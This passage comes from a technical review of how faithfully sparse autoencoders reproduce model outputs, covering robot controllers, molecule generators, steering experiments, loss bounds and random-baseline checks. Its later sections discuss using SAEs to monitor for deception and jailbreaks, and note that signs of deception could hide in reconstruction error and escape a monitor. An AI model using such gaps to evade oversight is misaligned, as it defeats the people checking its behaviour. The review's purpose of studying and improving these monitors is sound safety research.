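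*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) partly supports this account. It also found that an SAE reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% at every layer except the last. The study tested five other controllers that don't use discrete action tokens, including OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

In one condition, the researchers encoded each token's activation separately, as usual. In another, they averaged the activations over the action tokens and replaced each of those activations with the SAE's reconstruction of the average. The success rates below for the model without an SAE come from a separate set of runs and are averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

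| Controller | Without an SAE | Separate reconstructions | One averaged reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 83% |

OFT kept most of its success, which suggests that the output format matters, although OFT and OpenVLA also differ in training. But X-VLA lost almost half of its success despite its continuous outputs, so discrete tokens can't be the only cause of such failures.

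The averaged reconstructions ruined π0.5's performance even though its SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance. Grant and colleagues explain that the average no longer distinguishes approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. The 95% figure presumably measures how well the SAEs reconstruct the average, so it doesn't account for the information lost in averaging. Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs to give neighbouring tokens similar codes. These SAEs explained at least 97% of the variance in three of the controllers, but all five controllers succeeded less often.

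### Checks on the robot results

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that the damage at OpenVLA's layer 31 persists across SAEs trained with different random seeds. On 100 runs from one group of tasks, these SAEs gave an average success rate of 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 76% for the original model. For the action expert, the patched and original models both scored 98%.

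Where the patch is within the layer matters more. On another group of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 83% of runs when the researchers patched the MLP's output at layer 31, and in 67% when they patched the residual stream there.

OpenVLA's latents keep much, but not all, of the information in the original activations about whether a run will succeed. A classifier given each latent's average activity predicted success or failure with 79–93% accuracy, depending on the group of tasks. A classifier given the original activations reached 89–98%, and one given only the identity of the task reached 54–64%.

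None of these checks replaces OpenVLA's early-layer activations with random points that are as far from the originals as the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions are. The checks therefore don't rule out that the early layers are equally sensitive to any change of that size.

The good results for π0.5 also need some qualification. The action expert reads the backbone only through the attention keys and values that each layer stores, so a patch after layer 16 can change only the last layer's keys and values. The patch at layer 0 is a much harder test, and π0.5 passed that too. The variance figures for the backbone include padding and the empty slot for a third camera. On the positions that the model uses, they range from 0.852 to 0.995, so a fairly rough reconstruction was enough for these results.

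The reconstruction may have been good enough because the tasks are simple. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5's action expert with activations from a different task, the arm nearly always followed the path for that other task, regardless of what the camera showed. A controller that mostly selects from memorized movements could tolerate errors that would cause failure in a controller that has to work out each movement from scratch.

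*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* also reports an experiment that bears on whether harm accumulates. The researchers suppressed one influential latent in the action expert, starting from positions where the original model had succeeded. The success rate was 84% when they suppressed it for the last 10 steps before the expected finish, 71% for the last 30 steps and 17% for the whole run. This is consistent with accumulating harm, but a longer intervention is also more likely to include a critical moment. Applying a reconstruction to OpenVLA for only 10 steps and then removing it would directly test whether the harm compounds.

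### From movements to sentences

OpenVLA's drop to a 0% success rate is a poor predictor of how much generated text would degrade. The benchmark gives a robot no credit for an almost completed task, whereas a written answer tolerates many substitutions and may still be useful with one odd sentence.

A text model also can't stall in quite the same way as a robot arm, because its input grows with every token, while a motionless arm can receive the same image indefinitely. The closest equivalent is a repetition loop, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase because that phrase already fills the recent text.

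A robot's camera shows where the arm actually is, so the controller has a chance to correct a mistake, but a language model that has written a wrong date usually has only its own text to check it against. In both settings, a patched model that encounters unfamiliar inputs gives the SAE activations unlike those the SAE was trained on, which may make the next reconstruction worse.

### Validity of generated molecules

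Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer with 25 million parameters to write drug-like molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. For example, C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. A string is invalid if a ring or bracket never closes or an atom has too many bonds, so the model has to keep track of what it has already written to produce valid strings.

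In this experiment, SAEs of several sizes were trained at every layer, and the patched model generated molecules. The table gives results for the smallest and largest SAEs, including the number of different scaffolds (the ring systems and connecting chains at a molecule's core). The KL values are per token.

| Layer | KL, 2,048 latents | Valid | Scaffolds | KL, 8,192 latents | Valid | Scaffolds |
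|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 99.7% | 5,895 | 0.046 | 99.4% | 5,760 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 99.4% | 5,908 | 0.022 | 99.6% | 6,041 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 97.7% | 5,643 | 0.038 | 99.0% | 6,019 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 97.9% | 5,455 | 0.070 | 98.8% | 5,900 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 99.3% | 5,063 | 0.082 | 99.6% | 5,428 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 100.0% | 5,403 | 0.040 | 100.0% | 5,312 |

The original model's molecules are almost all valid, so the SAEs lowered validity by at most about 2 percentage points. For comparison, removing one randomly chosen attention head lowered validity to 90% on average, and removing the head that matters most for closing rings lowered it to 25%. Validity can therefore reveal serious damage, and the reconstructions caused little of it.

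But validity measures only one aspect of the output. With the small SAEs, patching layer 4 gives the highest KL and the fewest scaffolds, yet the resulting molecules are valid more often than those from layers 2 and 3. They also show the largest drop in a score for how hard a molecule is to synthesize. The patched model may be generating simpler structures, which are easier to write correctly. A scaffold count for the original model would show how much variety is lost through patching.

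The molecules are also short. The SAEs' training data contained about a billion tokens for 25 million molecules, or about 40 tokens each. In the worst case in the table, 2.3% of molecules were invalid. If a text model had the same failure rate per token, about 44% of its 1,000-token answers would contain at least one failure. The comparison is rough because an error in text seldom invalidates the whole output, as an unclosed ring does in a molecule, but it shows how a high success rate on short outputs can fall on long ones.

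### Codes predicted from written descriptions

EleutherAI researchers tried to replace the SAE's encoder with a language model that read a written description of each latent and predicted when the latent would be active. If the descriptions were good enough, part of the patched model could run on explanations in plain English.

This adds a second error to the ordinary one. If $\tilde{z}$ is the predicted code, the total error is

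$$x - (W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{z} + b_{\text{dec}}) = \epsilon(x) + W_{\text{dec}}(z - \tilde{z})$$

The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error, which remains even if every prediction is right. A more accurate SAE reduces this error but not the second term, which comes from predicting the wrong latents or values. Better descriptions reduce only that second term. To measure it separately, EleutherAI compared the results with the ordinary patched model's rather than the original model's.

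The experiments used an SAE at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 are active at a time. Keeping only the strongest 20% of the active latents gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. Reaching that level with randomly chosen active latents required keeping most of them.

The predictions fell well short of this. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 42% of the active latents from their descriptions, and a model almost nine times as large identified 44%. The strongest latents were easier to identify, but when the predictor missed some of them, the KL could exceed 10 nats. The test also favored the predictor, because the researchers supplied the correct values of the latents it identified and ignored those it wrongly predicted to be active.

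False alarms are the bigger obstacle. The predictor correctly ruled out about 90% of inactive latents but wrongly marked the other 13,000 as active. If these had the same strength as the 50 real ones and pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have about 260 times the squared length of the real signal. Even if the predictor ruled out 99.9% of inactive latents, 131 false alarms would remain. The predicted strengths also correlated weakly with the true values, at 0.21 at most. In preliminary tests, completely replacing the encoder almost destroyed the model's performance.

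EleutherAI concludes that identifying fewer than half of the active latents can be enough for "coherent" text (quotation marks in the original). It measured next-token KL and cross-entropy on short existing passages and did not rate generated text. The results make coherent output plausible under the test's favourable conditions, but only generation would show whether the text stays coherent as the errors carry over into the model's own input.

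### Separating the cost of reconstruction from the cost of steering

Many more papers report generated text from steered models, where researchers strengthen or suppress chosen latents. These results say something about reconstruction errors only if the paper separates them from the effect of the edit. Let $Q$ be any score for the output, such as accuracy or coherence, and let $\hat{x}'$ be the reconstruction after the edit. Then

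$$Q(\hat{x}') - Q(x) = \big[Q(\hat{x}) - Q(x)\big] + \big[Q(\hat{x}') - Q(\hat{x})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of reconstruction and the second is the effect of the edit. Comparing only the original model and the steered model gives the sum of the two effects. Separating them also requires $Q(\hat{x})$, which is measured in a run with reconstruction but no edit.

Besides the plain patches, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* sets individual latents in a robot policy to zero while keeping the reconstruction error. It compares randomly chosen latents with ones whose activity changes at key events, such as grasping an object.

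| Layer | Original | Reconstruction only | Random latent set to zero | Event-related latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 34.8% | 68.7% | 48.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 0 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 0.0% |

In OpenVLA, the reconstruction does more harm than either edit. If the researchers had dropped the error while editing, setting an irrelevant latent to zero would probably have appeared to lower performance by about 33 points. In the action expert, the reconstruction is harmless and the edit causes all the damage. A reader needs separate runs for the reconstruction and the edit to tell these cases apart.

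Reconstruction error can also make safety results ambiguous. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* strengthens latents that promote refusal, which makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks. The steering also lowers the model's scores on several benchmarks, even for harmless questions. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal may be entangled with general abilities, which assumes that strengthening the latents caused the drop. If the steered model ran on decoded latents without the reconstruction error added back, the reconstruction could have caused part of the drop, since patching without steering lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by about 5 points. This objection doesn't apply if the researchers added the error back.

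Reconstruction error can also skew comparisons between steering methods. Bhalla and colleagues drop the error when they steer with an SAE, but when they use a probe or a steering vector, they add a direction to the original activation. Reconstruction error therefore affects only the text generated with the SAE. The comparison can help someone choose between the methods as they stand, but it can't show whether the SAE's directions are worse for steering. An appendix to their paper examines reconstruction error separately.

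An effect of reconstruction can also be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Varadi and colleagues steer their molecule generator by adding latents from a reference molecule to the current code and decoding the result. The steered molecules were usually more similar to one another than those from the unpatched model. Some of that similarity could come from the reconstruction alone, which seems to reduce variety at some layers.

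*SAE-SSV* (2025) reports that its steering method sometimes increases the variety of a model's vocabulary. If unedited reconstructions did the same, the increase wouldn't be an effect of steering. The paper also compares its steering direction with random and orthogonal ones. These comparisons can control for reconstruction error if activations pass through the SAE in the same way in every condition.

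Varying the strength of an edit also helps show whether repetition comes from the edit or from the SAE's reconstruction. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering too strongly with current SAEs often makes a model repeat tokens. The edit is the likely cause if repetition appears only at high strength, but the reconstruction is the cause if the model already repeats tokens at zero strength with the reconstruction error dropped.

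An intervention that keeps the reconstruction error still needs a control of the same size. In π0.5's action expert, weakening a selected latent lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%. A change of the same length along a direction picked from a random set lowered it to 89%, so almost half of the drop might not be specific to the latent.

### Long answers from chat and reasoning models

None of the language-model studies named so far compares long answers from a chat or reasoning model with and without an unedited SAE patched in. Such a comparison may exist, but new SAEs aren't usually evaluated that way. He, Wang and colleagues' evaluation of their Qwen3 SAEs and the account of Qwen-Scope's training don't even include benchmark scores for the patched models.

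The results for robots and molecules leave open how much errors would accumulate in a patched reasoning model. Such a model might write thousands of tokens before it answers, which would give errors more time to accumulate than in any of the molecule experiments. But it might also detect a wrong step and redo it, which the molecule generator can't do because it never revises a string.

One experiment could show how the damage arises. The patched model would write the first 200 tokens of each solution to a set of maths problems whose answers a program can check. The original model would then receive the problem and those tokens, compute its own activations for them, and finish the solution.

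Suppose the original model solves 70% of the problems and the patched model solves 50%. If the original model solves only 52% when it finishes solutions that the patched model began, most of the drop comes from the patched model's early words. If it solves 68%, most of the drop comes from leaving the patch in place for the rest of the solution. The reverse experiment, in which the original model begins and the patched model finishes, would show whether a good start prevents the patched model's later errors.

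## What output fidelity shows about an SAE's reliability

Fidelity scores matter because people want to draw conclusions about the original model from its SAE. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* derives one such conclusion, an upper limit on the original model's loss, from measurements made using the patched model. It treats the SAE as faithful if that limit is low enough to be informative.

### A limit on the original model's loss

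On any passage, the original model's loss can't exceed the patched model's loss plus the difference between the two. The same holds for averages over all the text that a given source might produce. The paper's inequality adds one more term:

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \gamma + \Delta\,\eta$$

- $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss on new text from the source.
- $R(h_G)$ is the expected loss of a patched model whose SAE may use only the latents in a pool $G$. The pool contains every latent that was active at least once in a separate sample of text.
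- $\gamma$ is the average size of the difference in loss between the original model and the patched model with all its latents available.
- $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a latent outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, so $\Delta\eta$ covers the worst that missing latents could do.

Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so $\Delta$ would be infinite. The researchers therefore mix the model's probabilities half and half with equal probabilities for all $V$ vocabulary entries:

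$$\tilde{p}(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(v) + \tfrac{1}{2V}$$

For Llama-3-8B, this keeps every loss between about 1 and 18 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats) and makes $\Delta$ 16.97 bits.

Because the measurements come from a finite sample, the bound also needs a safety margin. With layer 30 patched and 10,000 test passages, the limit at 95% confidence is

$$6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 \approx 7.92 \text{ bits}$$

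where the last number is the margin. Giving every vocabulary entry the same probability would lead to a loss of 16.97 bits, and the paper counts any limit below that as informative.

The researchers acknowledge that testing the original model directly on the same number of passages gives a tighter limit on its loss, 5.50 bits, than using the SAE does. They bound the loss through the SAE to find out whether its reconstructions keep enough information for this method to work.

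The experiments covered eight layers of Llama-3-8B and also tested the patched models on benchmark questions. HellaSwag has four options per question, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The bound in the table leaves out the safety margin, so it is the lowest value that unlimited test text could give.

| Patched layer | Top-1 agreement | KL (bits) | Difference in loss (bits) | Bound (bits) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
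|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.05 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 27.3% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 11.14 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 25.2% | 50.9% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 7.70 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 30.6% | 52.6% |
| 16 | 18.1% | 5.93 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 40.3% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 36.2% | 3.87 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 44.1% | 56.0% |
| 24 | 46.6% | 2.96 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 54.1% | 64.6% |
| 28 | 49.6% | 3.06 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 56.2% | 59.2% |
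| 30 | 67.0% | 1.11 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| None | – | – | – | – | 63.4% | 70.5% |

Layers 4 to 16 fail no matter how much text the researchers use, while layers 20 to 30 can pass. Benchmark accuracy broadly follows the same pattern and is at or near chance for the earliest layers.

But the pass mark is very low. If the patched model does worse on nearly every passage, its loss is about $\gamma$ higher than the original's, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus $2\gamma$. The original loss is 5.29 bits, so an SAE can pass with a $\gamma$ of up to about 5.8 bits. At that $\gamma$, the patched model would typically give the actual next token less than a fiftieth of the probability the original model gives it.

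Layer 20 passes although the patched model's top token matches the original's at only 36% of positions. On WinoGrande, the patched model keeps less than a third of the original's advantage over guessing, no more than it keeps at layer 16, which fails. Even at layer 30, the KL of 1.11 bits (0.77 nats) is two to four times that of the dedicated SAEs in *SharedSAE*, though the models and texts differ. Passing therefore means that the SAE preserves something, and the KL and benchmark scores better indicate how much.

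The pool term can also change the bound when fidelity hasn't changed. When the researchers built layer 30's pool from 0.28 million tokens instead of 2.24 million, $\eta$ rose from 0.3% to 25% and the bound rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, but the patched model's loss hardly differed. If the pool were the whole dictionary, $\eta$ would be zero.

### Why the early layers fail

An early-layer SAE might do badly because its reconstructions are poor, or because the many layers after it amplify a small error. To separate these causes, the researchers ran the original activation and its reconstruction through the next few layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting distributions after each layer.

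At layers 4 and 8, the two already differed noticeably at the start, and the difference grew sharply within one or two layers. At layers 12 to 20, the difference started smaller but kept growing. At layers 24 to 30, it started small and stayed nearly flat. The later SAEs seem to benefit from both better reconstructions and less amplification, since the starting differences would have been about the same everywhere if the number of remaining layers were the only cause. GPT-2 small showed much less variation between layers, so this pattern isn't a general rule.

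The SAEs were also at a disadvantage. EleutherAI trained them to use 192 latents per token, but the researchers allowed only 64 so that all the models would have equally short codes. At layer 30, passing a stricter version of the bound took about 774,000 test passages with 16 latents, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. The researchers didn't try 192, and they varied the number at only one layer per model. The figures for layer 4 may therefore reflect the cut in active latents more than the SAE as EleutherAI trained it.

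The test text is a fixed set of 32-token passages from web pages, so the bound doesn't cover errors that a patched model would make when continuing its own output. The smoothing also understates the worst mistakes, because a patched model that gave the actual token a probability of one in a billion would get a loss of 18 bits instead of 30.

### What follows from a close match

Suppose a model patched with an SAE's reconstructions makes almost the same predictions as the original on a large sample of medical questions. The reconstructions must then contain enough information to produce those predictions. Statements about what the patched model predicts on such questions are also nearly true of the original, and a researcher can look for the reasons among the active latents without worrying that the discarded error contains information essential to the predictions.

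Even when the SAE preserves the output, the original model may have used information outside the latents. The reconstruction error can contain a second copy of the information in the latents, as Makelov and colleagues found with their necessity test. Later layers can also turn a wrong activation into the right prediction, which is a particular risk with SAEs trained on the model's output.

A close match also doesn't guarantee that an edit will have the same effect in both models. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes $\max(0, u)$, where $u$ is −0.1 with the original activation and −3 with the reconstruction. The unit outputs 0 either way, so the predictions match. Strengthening a latent so that $u$ rises by 1 changes the output to 0.9 with the original activation but leaves it at 0 with the reconstruction. A researcher who tested the edit only in the patched model would conclude that the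 latent has no effect. Claims about edits therefore need a separate test, preferably with the error added back.

The match holds only for text similar to the test text. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, the bound remained informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but failed on completely random tokens. For most users, a more relevant change is from web pages to conversations, or from existing text to the patched model's own writing. In the second case, the OpenVLA robot failed every task despite excellent reconstruction scores.

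None of this establishes that a latent's label is correct. The same study shuffled the dictionary so that each latent's value multiplied a different latent's direction, with the pairings held fixed. The difference in loss rose substantially in all three models, which confirms that the directions matter. But as the researchers point out, shuffling would also increase the difference for a dictionary that nobody could interpret.

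They also compared latents at layers 12 and 24 on two short logic puzzles, one of which ended just before the word "silent". With layer 12 patched, the model predicted an exclamation mark, and the words most closely associated with the active latents made no sense in context. With layer 24 patched, it predicted "silent", and one of the top latents was associated with "silent, silence, quiet". However, the method favours late layers because it involves interpreting each latent's direction as if it were already at the end of the network.

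### SAEs with random parts

If good scores implied meaningful latents, an SAE with meaningless latents should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder was random and fixed, so training could change only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

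The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents per token. The last two columns are SAEBench's sparse-probing score for a single latent and its RAVEL score for editing.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

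Interpretability scores were also close. A language model's descriptions of latents predicted their activity with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one with a near-random decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also patched the reconstructions into the language model. The SAEs with a near-random decoder, which use a newer design, did about as well on KL and cross-entropy as fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type, and sometimes better. The other two versions did somewhat worse. It is therefore hard to treat a given KL as proof that training found the right directions.

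The claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, though. The abstract compares trained SAEs with the best baseline for each measure, which is not always the same baseline. The baseline with a random decoder comes close on probing but does badly on editing, while the one with a near-random decoder does the reverse. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each setting had only three training runs.

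A "near random" latent can still have learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a near-random latent could be almost 30 times as closely aligned with a concept as a random direction would be. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept, but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful. When they raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69, while probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

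Their experiment with artificial data is easier to interpret because the true directions are known. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average and some far more common than others. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while a TopK SAE recovered 43%. The experiment has no language model, so it can't measure output fidelity, but an output fidelity score that mostly reflects common features would also fail to show that an SAE had missed the rare ones.

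Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on every measure. The same comparison would be useful for output fidelity. If an SAE has a KL of 0.20, a random-decoder baseline of 0.25 would mean that the learned directions contributed little to the score, while a baseline of 2.0 would mean that they contributed a lot.

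### Equal reconstructions from different dictionaries

Two training runs can also produce SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well but have different latents. Suppose the activation for a French legal text is $f + l$, where $f$ represents French, $l$ represents law, and the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. One SAE activates a separate latent for each vector. Another activates a single latent for French legal text, along $(f+l)/\sqrt{2}$, with the value $\sqrt{2}$. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the later layers receive the same input and every output comparison gives a perfect score. Generated text therefore can't be used to tell which SAE describes the model better. Editing the latents might help, since only the first SAE allows a researcher to remove "French" and keep "law".

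*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* measures how similar the decoder directions are in SAEs trained from different random seeds. Large random dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance, so the paper compares each score with the value for random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity was still within 1.5% of that chance level. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement about when latents are active and what they do took longer to improve.

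This fits what Korznikov and colleagues observed in one of their SAEs. After 5% of its training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If someone stopped training when the reconstruction curve flattened, the resulting latents could depend heavily on the random seed.

Some disagreement between training runs is harmless, such as when one SAE divides a concept more finely than another. But if a researcher claims that a particular latent explains a behaviour, a second SAE trained with a different seed should support a similar explanation, and measuring output fidelity can't replace checking this.

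### The dispute over whether fidelity is needed

People have argued since the early SAE releases about how much fidelity an SAE needs. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, described the reconstruction as fairly good because the model's loss, normally about 3.3 nats, stayed below 3.6 when the reconstruction replaced the activations at any one layer. A commenter objected that 0.3 nats was roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Another guessed that this was about right, but cautioned that the two figures came from different text and tokenizers. Bloom welcomed the comparison and offered to claim only that the scores were good compared with earlier results.

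He also compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, where one or two wrong letters can make a gene useless. Biologists repeat a sequencing run many times to check the result, and he suggested that researchers likewise train many SAEs on the same model and check whether the SAEs' results agree.

Another researcher tried to reproduce Bloom's figures and measured a loss of 6.45 with layer 1 patched. Bloom doubted this because he had sampled text from the model with an SAE in place and found it about as good as usual. They traced the discrepancy to the length of the test passages, which Bloom had limited to the 128 tokens used in training. Both measurements were correct for the text they used. The episode shows that informally reading a few samples is a poor substitute for a comparison that states its text length, prompts and noise floor.

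Someone replied to the first critic that the whole model's loss matters only to people who want to replace the whole model, and that explaining a narrow task, detecting lies or steering an answer might work with much less accurate reconstruction. The critic answered that good reconstruction on a narrow task is too easy to achieve. On a single fixed input, a layer always has the same activation, so a dictionary containing just that vector reconstructs it perfectly and explains nothing. The critic also saw little reason to expect the explanations from an SAE that fails on most text to hold in new situations, especially for something like deception, which may draw on the model's general abilities.

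Another participant doubted that models rely on a few general mechanisms. He thought models might instead combine a huge number of simple rules, in which case a narrow explanation could be correct and complete. He pointed out that the earlier explanation of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects had also worked on examples designed to break it. Neither side claimed to have proof.

In a small experiment from the same thread, an attention head in the original model attended to "Mary" and not "John", and keeping only the three strongest latents of the reconstruction preserved this. When the experimenter replaced "John" with "Martha", preserving the pattern took more latents. The fidelity an explanation needs thus depends on how fine a distinction it has to preserve, and a test whose alternatives are easy to tell apart can make a rough reconstruction look sufficient.

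### Uses that tolerate a large error

The critic's argument is weaker when the SAE's output can be checked directly. If a latent is supposed to detect requests for medical advice, a researcher can label a few hundred prompts and count its mistakes, so the patched model's loss hardly matters. The loss also matters little for steering with the error added back and for circuit graphs with error nodes. The important test for steering is whether the edit works and what else it changes. For a circuit graph, it is how much of the effect passes through the error nodes.

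Inferring that a concept is absent requires a more complete SAE than detecting one that is present. An active deception latent gives a monitor something to investigate, even if the SAE misses half of the model's other concepts. But if no deception latent is active, the monitor can safely conclude that the model isn't being deceptive only if signs of deception can't be hidden in the reconstruction error or spread over latents with other labels. High fidelity on ordinary text can't rule out either possibility, because deceptive answers may be too rare to affect the average.

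Google DeepMind's experiments show how such a gap can appear. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the layer 20 activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. Some of the harmless test prompts looked harmful, such as those that asked only for synonyms of words in a dangerous request.

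A linear probe on the original activations ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The best single SAE latent did clearly worse. A combination of about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on unfamiliar ones, although the researchers had expected sparse combinations to generalize better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

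They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions, a test that distinguishes information the SAE discarded from information it kept but spread over many latents. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on unfamiliar kinds. At that score it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, up from fewer than one in 1,000. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a fidelity test on familiar ones would have missed the loss.

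Better reconstruction would fix only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may lack some relevant directions, which is a failure of fidelity. But they also consider that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or may represent misleading cues as well as it represents the real signal. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They suspect a mixture of these causes. They decided to give SAE research lower priority and advised others to spend less effort on improving the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

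In the same project, SAEs helped the researchers find a flaw in their dataset. This needed very little fidelity, because the researchers could check what a latent suggested by reading the prompts. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. These corrections probably helped the linear probe as well.

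### Attributing a misaligned answer to latents

Claims based on OpenAI's latent attribution are harder to support because they concern text the model has generated. The method looks for latents that led a model to write a misaligned answer by comparing that answer with an acceptable one to the same prompt. Removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so attribution methods usually estimate their effects from gradients.

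Let $g_t$ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the activation at token $t$, and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$. The estimated contribution of that latent is $z_{t,i}\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$. The reconstruction error has a contribution too:

$$g_t \cdot x_t = \sum_i z_{t,i}\,(g_t \cdot d_i) + g_t \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + g_t \cdot \epsilon(x_t)$$

A list of the top latents leaves out the error term, $g_t \cdot \epsilon(x_t)$. If most of the difference between the two answers comes from that term, the listed latents explain only a minor part of it, even if every one has a convincing label. Reporting the error's share takes almost no extra computation, since the gradient is already available. The estimates are reliable only for small changes, so the top latents still need testing with real edits.

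A low KL on web text would be weak support for such a claim. A closer check is to compute the log-probabilities of the same pairs of answers in both models. Suppose the original model gives the misaligned answer a log-probability of −50 and the acceptable one −52, so the misaligned answer is about seven times as likely. If the patched model gives them −58 and −55, the acceptable answer is about 20 times as likely, and the reconstruction has lost whatever made the original model prefer the misaligned one.

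Even if the preference survives, those tokens came from the original model, so the patched model should also answer the prompts itself, without any edits. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should then count the misaligned ones. If the original gives misaligned answers to 30% of the prompts and the patched model to 29%, the reconstruction preserves the behaviour, and it makes sense to test whether suppressing the top latents (with the error added back) lowers the rate more than suppressing random latents of similar strength. If the unedited patched model gives misaligned answers to only 5%, much of the cause is probably in the error, and the latents' attribution scores can't be used to identify it.
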